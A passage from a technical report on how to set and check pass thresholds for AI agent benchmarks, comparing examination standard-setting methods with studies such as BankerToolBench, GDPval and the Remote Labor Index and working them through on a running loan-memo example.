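where *n* is the number of memos, *b* the borderline rating, and *m* and *v* the mean and variance of the ratings. Take 60 memos, with *s* at 10 points and *v* at 1. The standard error is 1.3 points if the average rating is 3, and 1.8 points if it is 4, because the borderline is then further from most of the data. If 12 of the 60 memos are borderline and their scores vary by the same 10 points, the mean of that group has a standard error of 2.9 points. With only 20 memos, the regression's standard error rises to between 2.2 and 3.2 points.

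#### A bias from strict and lenient examiners

Testing more candidates does not remove every error. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* examined PLAB2, a clinical examination for doctors who qualified outside the United Kingdom. Borderline regression set the pass marks about 3 percent higher than the researchers' model suggests they should be, both for single stations and for the whole examination. This happened mainly because some examiners are stricter than others, which adds error to the data and flattens the fitted line.

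The memo example shows why a flatter line moves the cut score. A regression line always passes through the point defined by the average rating and the average score. Suppose the average rating is 4, the average score is 80, and rating errors reduce the slope from 10 to 8. The line becomes 48 + 8 × rating, so the cut score at a rating of 3 rises from 70 to 72. If most memos are poor, with an average rating of 2 and an average score of 60, the flatter line is 44 + 8 × rating and the cut score falls from 70 to 68.

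The direction of the bias thus depends on whether typical work is better or worse than borderline. PLAB2's pass mark falls fairly low in the range of candidates' ability, so borderline regression sets it too high. The researchers expect the same problem in similar examinations, but say that the error could go the other way elsewhere. On a hard agent benchmark, where most deliverables fall short, borderline regression would probably set the threshold too low. Averaging several people's ratings of each deliverable would reduce the bias.

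### Body of Work

The methods above were developed for tests that give each candidate one total score. Kingston and three colleagues designed the Body of Work method, published in 2001, for tests that mix formats such as essays and short answers. Judges look at everything a student produced and assign the whole set to one level. This suits agents that submit several files at once, since a good spreadsheet is of little use if the slides contradict it.

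In the procedure Cizek and colleagues describe, organizers first look through as many as 1,000 scored pieces of student work and choose 40 to 50 that cover the range of scores. In the first round, called range finding, the judges sort these into performance levels without knowing the scores. The results show which scores are still in doubt. For example, if no judge places any work scoring below 17 points in the second-lowest level, the organizers drop that work. In the second round, called pinpointing, they add more work with scores close to the likely cuts.

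The cut score comes from logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the judges' decisions:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × score

Here *p* is the probability that judges put a piece of work in the higher level. The cut score is the score at which *p* is 50 percent, or −*a*/*b*. In an illustration by Cizek and colleagues, 20 judges make 360 ratings of 40 pieces of work on a 50-point language test. The cuts between the four levels fall at about 20, 29 and 39 points, although the judges' ratings overlap a good deal.

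The curve fitted to the verdicts on the bank's fifty memos has *a* = −8.99 and *b* = 0.1325. It reaches 50 percent at about 68 points, so the cut score is again 70 after rounding up. But even if all fifty verdicts are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 74 points. Because 74 rounds up to 80, the data are also compatible with a cut score of 80. Four times as many memos would halve the width of the interval.

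A simpler, related method sets the cut score without the curve. Judges divide each level into low, middle and high, and the cut score between two levels is the average score of the work just below and just above the boundary. The average can be skewed if one of those two groups is much larger than the other.

### Weighing false passes against false fails

A cut at the 50 percent point treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Cizek mentions that panels could instead choose the score that minimizes the overall impact of errors, and recommends that they discuss the consequences of errors during training.

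Let *p* be the probability that a memo with a given score is acceptable. If the bank passes the memo, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false pass, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false pass). If the bank fails it, the expected cost is *p* × C(false fail). Passing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C(false pass) < *p* × C(false fail)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false pass) / (C(false pass) + C(false fail))

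If wrongly accepting a memo is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the bar is 50 percent acceptable memos at the cut score. Suppose a wrongly rejected memo takes an analyst three hours to rewrite, while a wrongly accepted one does the bank as much harm as nine hours of lost work. False passes are then three times as harmful, so the bar is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent. Only half of the memos at 70 points are acceptable, but 80 percent of those at 80 points are, so the cut score moves to 80.

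Counting the errors among the fifty memos confirms this:

| Cut score | False passes | False fails | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, false passes three times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 43 |
| 70 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| 80 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 90 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

With equal costs, 70 and 80 tie because the memos at 70 points split evenly.

Examination boards often make a cruder adjustment. *How to set the bar* adds one standard error of measurement to the pass mark from borderline regression, which protects against false passes. It calculates the standard error as the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), which comes to about half a standard deviation. The bank's fifty scores have a standard deviation of 14, so the memo's cut score would rise by 7 points to 77, and in practice to 80. The Dubai study of language models as Angoff judges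 lowered its pass mark by one standard error, which protects against false fails. Neither adjustment takes into account how serious each kind of error is.

The cost rule requires a lot of data when false passes are very expensive. If a false pass costs 99 times as much as a false fail, at least 99 percent of memos at the cut score must be acceptable. All ten memos at 90 points were acceptable, but that would still happen about 5 percent of the time if only 74 percent of such memos were acceptable. Ruling out a rate below 99 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 memos, all of them acceptable. If the bank can't show that any score meets the required rate, it should not set a cut score, and somebody should read every memo.

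### BankerToolBench's cut of 80 percent

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, April 2026) contains the study closest to these methods among agent benchmarks. The benchmark has 100 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet and summarizing it in slides. Its rubrics average 150 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 10. A model grader applies the criteria, and the score is the weighted percentage met. The grader agreed with bankers about as well as the bankers agreed with each other.

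To find out what the scores mean, Lau and colleagues had 21 bankers give 172 ratings to deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bankers rated how close each deliverable was to something they would send to their boss, on a five-level scale: unusable, needs major rework, needs moderate edits, needs light edits, and sendable as it is. No deliverable received the top rating, so the researchers counted "needs light edits" or better as acceptable.

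They then looked for the cut score *T* with the highest relative risk:

relative risk = P(acceptable | score ≥ *T*) / P(acceptable | score < *T*)

The best cut was 80 percent, with a relative risk of 3.35, meaning that deliverables at or above the cut were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those below it. Where more than one banker had rated a deliverable, the second was 3.68 times as likely to find it acceptable if the first had. Lau and colleagues conclude that the cut predicts a banker's verdict nearly as well as another banker does. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 16 percent of the tasks at this cut, and 13 percent in all three of its runs.

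This method improves on choosing 80 or 85 percent by argument because it bases the threshold on what users said about actual work. The choice of relative risk is harder to defend.

The relative risk doesn't show how much of the passing work is acceptable. It is 3.35 if 67 percent of the deliverables above the cut are acceptable and 20 percent of those below are. It is also 3.35 if the figures are about 17 and 5 percent, in which case five passes in six are false. A bank deciding whether to trust a pass needs the probability that a deliverable above the cut is acceptable.

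Relative risk can also favour a cut that is plainly too low, as the bank's fifty memos show:

| Cut score | Acceptable at or above the cut | Acceptable below the cut | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| 70 | 77% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 80 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 90 | 100% | 43% | 2.4 |

The ratio is highest at 60 points, even though seven in ten memos with that score are unacceptable. It is high because almost no memos below 60 are acceptable, so the divisor is small. If the credit officers had also rejected the one acceptable memo at 50 points, the ratio would be infinite. A single verdict on a low-scoring memo can therefore determine the threshold.

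Lau and colleagues also calculated the 3.35 from the same ratings they had used to choose the cut, which makes it somewhat optimistic. If the rated deliverables were typical, at most about 16 percent of them passed, so only about 28 of the 172 ratings, at most, came from above the cut. Testing the cut on new ratings would show how much, if at all, the ratio drops.

A separate problem is that the bankers never saw a deliverable they would send unchanged, so their ratings can't show what score such work would get. Bankers had produced a model deliverable for every task, and Lau and colleagues could have mixed some of these in without telling the raters, as METR did with human-written patches. That would have shown whether bankers judge their colleagues' work ready to send and how it scores on the rubric.

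A pass currently means "needs light edits" at best, and even that is doubtful. Bankers had confirmed that failing any criterion of the highest weight would make a deliverable unacceptable to share with a client. GPT-5.4 met all of these critical criteria in only 2 percent of the tasks, so at least seven-eighths of its passes contain an error that bankers consider critical. Someone has to find and fix that error before the work goes out, and fixing it in a financial model may take much more than light editing.

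The ratings may also be too generous. In a separate blind comparison of deliverables, many bankers later admitted that they had forgotten to check whether key spreadsheet values came from formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 often typed in the values directly, which makes the spreadsheet useless to anyone who wants to change an assumption. Raters can miss such a flaw when they make a brief overall judgement, but they will catch it if they use a rubric that lists it.

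The bankers in the study also estimated the probability of a bad outcome if they submitted the deliverable unchanged, in six bands from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, and said whether they would work from it or start again. An evaluator could develop a better rule by plotting both answers against the score. A bank that edits every draft could set the threshold at the score where most bankers would rather keep the draft than start again. A bank that wants to send the work unedited could use the probability of a bad outcome in the cost rule.

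### AgentLens and Youden's index

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different statistic to set a threshold for judging how software agents work. The system scores the steps an agent took on a SWE-bench Verified problem, for example whether it explored the code, made the change and tested it in a sensible order. It also compares these steps with other successful runs on the same problem. It aims to find "lucky passes", where the final code passes the tests after a poor process such as repeated blind retries.

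Sahoo and colleagues chose the cut by Youden's index, a common measure in medical testing. For a pass threshold it is

J = share of acceptable work that passes + share of unacceptable work that fails − 1

On the bank's memos, J is 0.55 at a cut of 70 and 0.58 at 80, so 80 is the better cut by this measure. That is more sensible than the 60 that relative risk gives, but it depends on the mix of memos in the sample. Lowering the cut to include one more score raises J only if that score has a larger share of all the acceptable memos than of all the unacceptable ones, which happens when the percentage of acceptable memos at that score is higher than in the whole sample. In the sample, 27 of the 50 memos (54 percent) are acceptable, but only 50 percent of those scoring 70 are, so memos scoring 70 fail.

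Youden's index is thus a version of the cost rule in which the bar equals the overall share of acceptable work. If agents improve until 90 percent of the memos in the sample are acceptable, the bar rises to 90 percent, even though the bank's costs have not changed. The index is a good measure of how well a score separates two groups, but an evaluator who knows the costs has no reason to set a threshold with it.

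In AgentLens, "acceptable" meant that the code passed the tests. Nobody judged whether the process was good enough. On 278 pilot runs, the score that best separated passing from failing runs was 46.4. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up to 47, applied it only to passing runs, and called the 122 of 1,136 (10.7 percent) that scored below it "lucky." The label means that a successful run resembled the failed ones, which may be a useful warning but is not a standard of good work. The researchers themselves classified 15 of the 122 runs as taking a valid but unusual route.

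They also moved the cut to a different scale. The 46.4 came from one combination of measures, but they apply the 47 to another, which gives every passing run 10 extra points. Without those points, the cut for passing runs is 37. No pilot result shows that 37 or 47 is the right cut on the second scale. They say the line at 70 between "solid" and "ideal" runs is only a reporting convention.

AgentLens has one advantage over the banking study, because Sahoo and colleagues fixed the threshold on the pilot runs and then applied it unchanged to a separate, larger set. The original combination of measures correctly classified 72 percent of those runs as passing or failing, whereas calling every run a pass would have been right 63 percent of the time.

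### Borderline work on demand

Examination boards can only use the candidates who sit the exam, and few of them may be borderline. Evaluators of AI agents can run weak and strong models on the same task, vary the time they get, and repeat until there are enough memos at every score. After a first round of judging, they can have the agents produce another fifty memos near the likely cut score. Having enough memos there removes the main weakness of the borderline group method and makes the pinpointing round of the Body of Work method much easier.

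Contrasting groups, logistic regression and the cost rule all still work on such a sample, because choosing ten memos at each score doesn't distort the percentage that are acceptable at a given score. But relative risk and Youden's index depend on how many good and bad memos the evaluator happened to include. If the bank had collected thirty memos at 90 points instead of ten, all of them acceptable, 67 percent of the sample would be acceptable and Youden's bar would rise from 54 to 67 percent.

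The evaluator could also make borderline memos by damaging good ones, for example by deleting the leases from the debt total. These memos are useful for checking whether judges notice a given error, but they are less suitable for setting the cut. A weak agent's memo usually has several related flaws, so an otherwise perfect memo with one deletion may not resemble anything an agent would write.

Judges' time is now the scarce resource. If a credit officer needs 20 minutes per memo, three officers reading fifty memos each will spend 50 hours. Investment-banking deliverables take much longer to check. It makes sense to spend most of that time on work near the cut, since verdicts on hopeless or excellent work have little effect on where the cut falls. Scores are also least informative near the cut. In blind comparisons, bankers preferred the deliverable with the higher BankerToolBench score 98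 percent of the time when GPT-5.4 was compared with the much weaker Grok 4, and 76 percent of the time when it was compared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores are closer. Both figures exclude ties.

### When to refit the threshold

A cut score set from real work depends on which agents produced the work. All ten memos that scored 90 in the bank's sample were acceptable, presumably because the one criterion they missed was minor, such as the references. Suppose the next generation of agents always adds references but sometimes overlooks the leases. A memo that misses only the leases also scores 90, but its debt total is wrong and the bank can't use it. Passing with the same rubric and cut score would then be weaker evidence that a memo is acceptable.

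A new agent may instead make fewer errors that no criterion covers, so that most of its memos are acceptable even at 70 points. The old cut of 80 would then fail many acceptable memos.

BankerToolBench is exposed to both risks. It derives its cut from the work of two models but applies it to nine, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer ones since. Even between the original two, Claude Opus 4.6 was better at presentation and GPT-5.4 at technical correctness. Fitting a separate curve for each would show whether a score of 80 percent means the same for both. If it does not, a single cut for all models is hard to justify.

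Refitting for every new model would be expensive, but a small check is enough to show whether it is necessary. Credit officers could read 20 of the new agent's memos that score 80 points, without knowing which agent wrote them. Based on the old data, about 16 should be acceptable. If the true share is still 80 percent, there is only about a 3 percent chance that 12 or fewer will be acceptable, so a result that low is a good reason to refit. A result of 19 or 20 would suggest that the cut may have become too strict, and the officers could then read some memos that score 70 points. The batch should also include a few memos from the original sample, because a change in the results may come from the officers becoming stricter or more lenient rather than from the new agent.

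Some changes call for a refit without any check. A new rubric, a new grader or a different set of tasks changes what the scores mean, so the old verdicts no longer apply. The bank also needs new verdicts if it changes its description of an acceptable memo. If only the costs change, for instance because an analyst will now review every memo before the committee sees it, the bank can keep the old verdicts and recalculate the bar.

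## Setting the threshold by comparison with people or a target pass rate

The bank could use a relative standard, under which a loan memo passes if it is at least as good as a memo by one of the bank's own analysts, instead of scoring the memo on a rubric. According to Cizek, absolute standards had replaced relative ones in much of testing by the 1970s. Evaluators of AI agents have brought relative standards back, partly because a grader who can compare the agent's work with a professional's can do without a rubric.

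The analyst's memo also stays the same when agents improve, unlike a group average. Evaluators can instead work backwards from a target pass rate by deciding what share of the work should pass, then looking for the cut score that produces it.

### GDPval's blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work and supplied the deliverables that models have to match. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

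For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons with the professionals. Newer models have passed 50 percent.

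The experts could sometimes guess who had written what. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert who disliked AI writing could therefore have recognized it and scored it lower.

GDPval uses two thresholds. A deliverable passes if it is at least as good as the professional's, and a system reaches what Patwardhan and colleagues call parity when 50 percent of its deliverables pass. Counting ties as passes makes parity slightly too easy to reach. Suppose an agent's memos are exactly as good as the analysts' overall, and one comparison in ten is a tie. The agent then wins 45 percent of comparisons, ties 10 percent and loses 45 percent, so 55 percent of its memos pass.

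Patwardhan and colleagues mention that they could later replace the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong models, so that scores never reach a ceiling. This would keep the benchmark useful for ranking models, but without a fixed reference, a pass would mean something different after every replacement.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to 240 whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who sold the researchers samples of past work with the client's brief and input files. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633.

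The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to an overall judgement. Evaluators look at the brief, the professional's deliverable and the agent's, and choose one of three ratings:

1. The agent's deliverable satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
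2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

A deliverable passes if at least two of three evaluators give it a 2 or a 3. The evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's. They took 11.4 minutes on average, much less time than GDPval's experts took.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of careful judging when nearly every deliverable fails, because two evaluators who each passed 3 percent of them at random would agree 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

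In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six of 240. The best published result then rose to 4.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The test setup contributed along with better models. For the tests of Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize its drafts. The professionals' deliverables stayed the same throughout, so a pass in late 2026 represents the same standard as a pass in 2025, provided the evaluators have not become stricter or more lenient.

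### Parity and acceptability

The index's ratings combine two questions, whether the work matches the professional's and whether a client would accept it. Usually the answers agree, but two of the four possible combinations have no clear rating:

| | A client would accept it | A client would not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the professional's | 2 or 3 | No clear rating |
| Worse than the professional's | No clear rating | 1 |

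Work that is worse than an expert's but still usable seems to be common. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that another expert had judged worse than a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the professional's was stronger. Roughly 71 percent of the ratings described usable work, including about 23 percent in which the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version. The other 29 percent were "bad" or "catastrophic".

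GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent. If every winning deliverable was usable, and 71 percent of the rest were too, the share of usable work was

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 ≈ 0.82

A win rate of 39 percent may therefore correspond to an acceptance rate of about 82 percent. The acceptance rate is rough and possibly too high. Nobody checked whether the winning deliverables were usable. The examples of "bad" work were rambling, irrelevant or incoherent answers, so an expert might not have known how to rate a polished memo with the wrong debt total.

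The difference matters a lot for GDPval's estimate of how much time a model saves. In one scenario, an expert has the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the win rate. For GPT-5, M is about 4 minutes, R is 109 and H is 404. A w of 0.39 gives about 360 minutes, so working with the model is 1.12 times as fast as working without it. But an expert who needs usable work, and does not care whether a colleague would have done better, should replace w with the acceptance rate. At 82 percent the expected time drops to about 186 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast.

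Conversely, the professional's deliverable may itself be unacceptable, a possibility that Patwardhan and colleagues say their cost estimates leave out. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches they reviewed. If the bank's analyst also overlooked the lease obligations, an agent's memo with the same omission can tie with the analyst's and pass.

For the same reason, a 50 percent win rate does not imply that half of an agent's work is acceptable. Suppose the agent's memos and the analysts' are equally good overall, so the agent wins half of the comparisons, leaving ties aside. The agent's acceptance rate could still be 100 percent, if both always produce memos that the committee can rely on, or zero, if both always leave out the leases.

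Evaluators could avoid the confusion by asking graders separately which deliverable is better and whether they would use each one. The second question takes little extra time because the grader has already read both deliverables, and its answers also show how often professionals' own work is acceptable. The bank needs the first answer to decide whether to give an analyst's job to the agent, and the second to decide whether a memo can go to the committee.

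### Comparing answers or scoring them

Comparisons may still be a better way of collecting judgements than rubrics. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench*, using 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers then alternated between two methods. On one task, a lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, using a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. On the next, the lawyer compared three answers, again one from each level, in pairs.

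The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did. When the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring an answer took 4.73.

A single lawyer does much worse than one would expect from 0.908. Individual comparisons favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, against 54.2 percent for rubric scores. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task, and if 17 lawyers each independently have a 66.9 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. Pooling doesn't help as much if a rubric omits whatever makes one answer better, because every lawyer who uses it misses the same thing.

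Length also explains part of the result. In 99.3 percent of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was the longer one. Yang and colleagues had some of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, it accounts for half of that 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points. On that assumption, about 66 percent of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance is associated with length. Longer legal answers can cover more exceptions and so may be better, which means the preference for them is not necessarily a bias. The follow-up covered only comparisons, so it does not show how rubric scores would have changed.

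The study supports using comparisons to rank answers, which is a different task from deciding which answers pass. In about three-quarters of cases, answers from two different levels received the same points on a given criterion, which makes a rubric poor at ranking. But if all three answers contain everything the client needs, a rubric that checks only for those things should give them the same score. Rubrics also show why an answer failed, whereas a lawyer's preference doesn't show the writer what to correct.

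### From comparisons to a cut score

Evaluators can turn comparisons into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues used to pool the lawyers' choices. It gives each deliverable a position θ, chosen to fit all the comparisons as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

If memo A beats memo B in three comparisons out of four, A's position is about 1.1 (ln 3) above B's. The model can also predict the result for two memos that nobody has compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them.

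The formula uses only differences between positions. Adding 5 to every position changes none of the predictions, so no position means "good enough" by itself. To get a cut score, the evaluator needs an anchor, a deliverable whose quality people have judged separately. Say that the credit committee has agreed that one memo is only just acceptable, and the evaluator sets its position at 0. An analyst's memo is at 1.6. Three memos by agents might come out like this:

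| Agent's memo | Position | Chance of beating the borderline memo | Chance of beating the analyst's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.1 | 75% | 38% |
| Q | 0.3 | 57% | 21% |
| R | −0.8 | 31% | 8% |

If a memo must have at least an even chance of beating the anchor to pass, P and Q pass when the anchor is the borderline memo, but none of the three passes when the anchor is the analyst's memo. The choice of anchor therefore sets the threshold, and someone still has to decide that the anchor is borderline.

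The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) scores agents on an Elo scale, where professionals are fixed at 1,000 and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The scale shows progress even among agents that fail almost every project, because evaluators can judge which of two failures is closer to success. It is less reliable near the threshold. Manus scored 509, which implies a 5.6 percent chance against the professionals, but evaluators found 2.5 percent by direct comparison. Evaluators should therefore compare deliverables directly with the professionals' work before passing or failing them.

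Using several borderline memos as anchors is safer than using one, because a single memo may have an unusual mix of strengths. The evaluator also needs a fair number of comparisons, because a memo that beats the anchor in 13 of 25 could have a true chance of winning from about 32 to 72 percent.

### The Beuk and Hofstee compromises

Examination boards sometimes find that a cut score that seems reasonable in principle would fail most candidates. Compromise methods take both the content of the test and the failure rate into account. Cizek describes the two best-known methods, Beuk's and Hofstee's.

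Beuk's method of 1984 asks each judge for the minimum score that should pass and the pass rate that the judge expects. The organizers then compare these answers with the real results. The bank's sample from the previous section had ten memos at each score from 50 to 90, so the pass rate at a given cut is roughly

pass rate = 200 − 2 × cut

Suppose the credit officers' average cut is 76, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and they expect 72 percent of memos to pass, with a standard deviation of 9. According to the formula, only 48 percent would pass at 76. Beuk draws a line through the officers' two averages, with a slope equal to the ratio of the standard deviations, here 9 / 4.5 = 2:

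pass rate = 72 + 2 × (cut − 76)

The two lines meet at a cut of 70 and a pass rate of 60 percent. The slope makes the compromise larger on the question where the judges disagree more. If the standard deviations were 2 and 20, the slope would be 10 and the cut would fall only to 74, which rounds up to 80 on this rubric.

Hofstee's method of 1983 asks for limits instead of expectations. Each judge names the lowest acceptable cut, even if everyone passes, and the highest acceptable cut, even if everyone fails. The judge also names the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. Suppose the officers' average answers are cuts of 60 and 80 and failure rates of 20 and 60 percent. The organizers draw a line from the highest cut and lowest failure rate to the lowest cut and highest failure rate:

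cut = 90 − failure rate / 2

In the bank's sample, the failure rate in percent is 2 × cut − 100. The line meets these failure rates at a cut of 70, where 40 percent of the memos fail.

Hofstee's method can also return no answer. If every memo had scored 30 points less, 80 percent would fail even at the lowest acceptable cut of 60. The officers accept a fail rate of at most 60 percent, so the line would end before it reached the results. Extending the line would give a cut of 55, which is below the officers' minimum. The same problem arises with very strong memos, if fewer than 20 percent fail at the highest acceptable cut. In both cases no cut meets all the officers' limits, so they have to decide which limit to drop.

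If 90 percent of a class of trained doctors fail, the test or the cut score is probably at fault, because their training gives us reason to expect most of them to pass. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect that most AI agents can write a good loan memo, so their failure rate is weak evidence of whether the cut is right. Using that rate would also make the threshold change with the agents' performance. If all fifty memos improved by 10 points and the officers gave the same answers, Beuk's method would raise the cut from 70 to 75, in practice 80.

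The bank could instead apply either method to memos by its analysts. If most of the memos the committee has relied on would fail, the officers have good reason to reconsider their cut score.

### Choosing a cutoff for its pass rate

The compromise methods conflict with the 1999 testing Standards, which say that nobody should adjust the passing level of a credential to control how many people pass. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a pass is supposed to mean that the committee can rely on a memo, whether a memo passes shouldn't depend on how many others do.

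A benchmark's designer may nevertheless want low scores, because a benchmark that agents have nearly solved attracts less interest. Raising the cutoff is an easy way to get them. On EverydayBench, raising it from 85 to 90 percent lowers Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate from 55 to 34 percent for the same deliverables. Readers would probably conclude that two-thirds of the agent's work is unacceptable, although the designer chose the cutoff only to leave room for improvement. A company that sells agents wants high scores, and lowering the cutoff to please it would be just as misleading.

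Designers can let pass rates influence the cutoff without any such motive. JoyFrontBench set its 80 percent cutoff partly by comparing pass rates on a separate set of problems. It would have been better to base the cutoff on users' needs, before seeing any pass rates.

Setting a model grader's threshold to match a pass rate is also risky. The Center for AI Safety built such a grader for the Remote Labor Index and tuned its threshold on four earlier models, so that it passed about 3 percent of their deliverables, close to the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. On two newer models, the grader passed many more deliverables than the human evaluators did. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, compared with the evaluators' 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with their 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Even when a grader's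 pass rate matches that of human evaluators, it may not pass the same deliverables.

If a benchmark exists only to rank agents, its designer can reasonably choose the cutoff that separates them best, but should say so and should not call the passing work acceptable. A designer who also wants a pass to mean that the work is good enough to use can keep the cutoff at that standard and add harder tasks to separate the agents, though scores will fall.

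## How far graders agree and what biases them

Two credit officers reading the same loan memo can disagree about a single criterion, such as whether one sentence on falling sales counts as a test of the forecast. They can also agree on all ten criteria but disagree about whether the memo is good enough for the committee. Or they can disagree about the cut score, with one officer passing any memo with 70 points and the other requiring 80. High agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee high agreement on the others. If two graders agree on each criterion 84.6 percent of the time, independently of the other criteria, they will agree on all ten about 19 percent of the time (0.846^10).

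### Agreement in recent benchmarks

Most published agreement figures are for single criteria. The table below includes two benchmarks not yet described in this report. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 professional tasks that depend on visual material such as blueprints and radiographs. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models design English lessons and teaching materials. It reports agreement between people as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of raters and for incomplete data.

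| Benchmark | What graders judge | People with each other | Model grader with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two deliverables is better | 71% | 66% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| BankerToolBench | One criterion | 84.6% (kappa 0.69–0.82) | 88.2% (kappa 0.76) | Lau and colleagues |
| EverydayBench | One component, scored 1 to 5 | kappa 0.642 | kappa 0.628 | Huang and colleagues |
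| EverydayBench | Whether a web page supports a claim | kappa 0.810 | kappa 0.709 | Huang and colleagues |
| MKA | One criterion | 99.8% (kappa 0.996) | 96.2% (kappa 0.91) | Singh and colleagues |
| JoyFrontBench | One criterion | not given | 83.47% (kappa 0.651) | Qiao and colleagues |
| L2-Bench | One criterion | 89.8% (alpha 0.362) | 92.3% (kappa 0.746) | Edgell and colleagues |

People agree most where the criteria leave little to judge. MKA's criteria specify the expected value or tolerance, so three experts checking the same deliverable were unanimous on 99.7 percent of the criteria. The study covered only criteria with high weights, so the result may not apply to minor formatting points. Singh and colleagues write that their grader reaches 96.4 percent of the agreement between experts, since it agrees with an expert on 96.2 percent of the criteria and two experts agree on 99.8 percent.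 Comparing disagreements is less favorable to the grader, which disagrees with an expert on 3.8 percent of the criteria, 19 times the 0.2 percent on which two experts disagree.

The five-point gap on GDPval is also larger than it looks, because two people choosing the better deliverable at random would agree half the time, leaving ties aside. Expert agreement is 21 points above that chance level, and the model grader's agreement is 16 points above it, about three-quarters as far.

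Only the GDPval figures cover whole deliverables, and none of the figures shows whether people agree on where to set the cut score. To measure that agreement, an evaluator needs the spread of judges' cut scores, which ranged from 59 to 81 percent among the faculty in the Dubai study of Angoff panels.

### When nearly every verdict is a pass

On L2-Bench, 89.8 percent raw agreement goes with an alpha of only 0.362. If both figures come from the same ratings, they imply a chance agreement of

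(0.898 − 0.362) / (1 − 0.362) = 0.84

Two raters who each gave one verdict, presumably a pass, at random on about 91 percent of criteria would agree about 84 percent of the time, because 0.91² + 0.09² is about 0.84. The practitioners agreed only six percentage points more often than that.

The practitioners disagree mostly about failures. If each marks 8.8 percent of the criteria as failed and two of them disagree on 10.2 percent, they both mark the same 3.7 percent as failed. So when one practitioner marks a criterion as failed, another does the same only about 42 percent of the time. This matters more for a pass threshold than their 89.8 percent overall agreement, because the purpose of grading is to find the work that should fail.

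Edgell and colleagues interpret the disagreement as information about a complex subject, which is reasonable because teachers do follow different methods. They also take the raw agreement as a sign that the practitioners share an idea of good work, which is doubtful because chance alone would produce 84 percent agreement.

Edgell and colleagues warn that the model grader's kappa of 0.746 is not comparable with the practitioners' 0.362. They compared the grader with the majority vote of several practitioners, which removes some individual mistakes. If three raters are each right 85 percent of the time, independently, any two of them agree 74.5 percent of the time. A perfect grader would agree with any one of them 85 percent of the time and with their majority vote 94 percent of the time.

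### Why no kappa value certifies a grader

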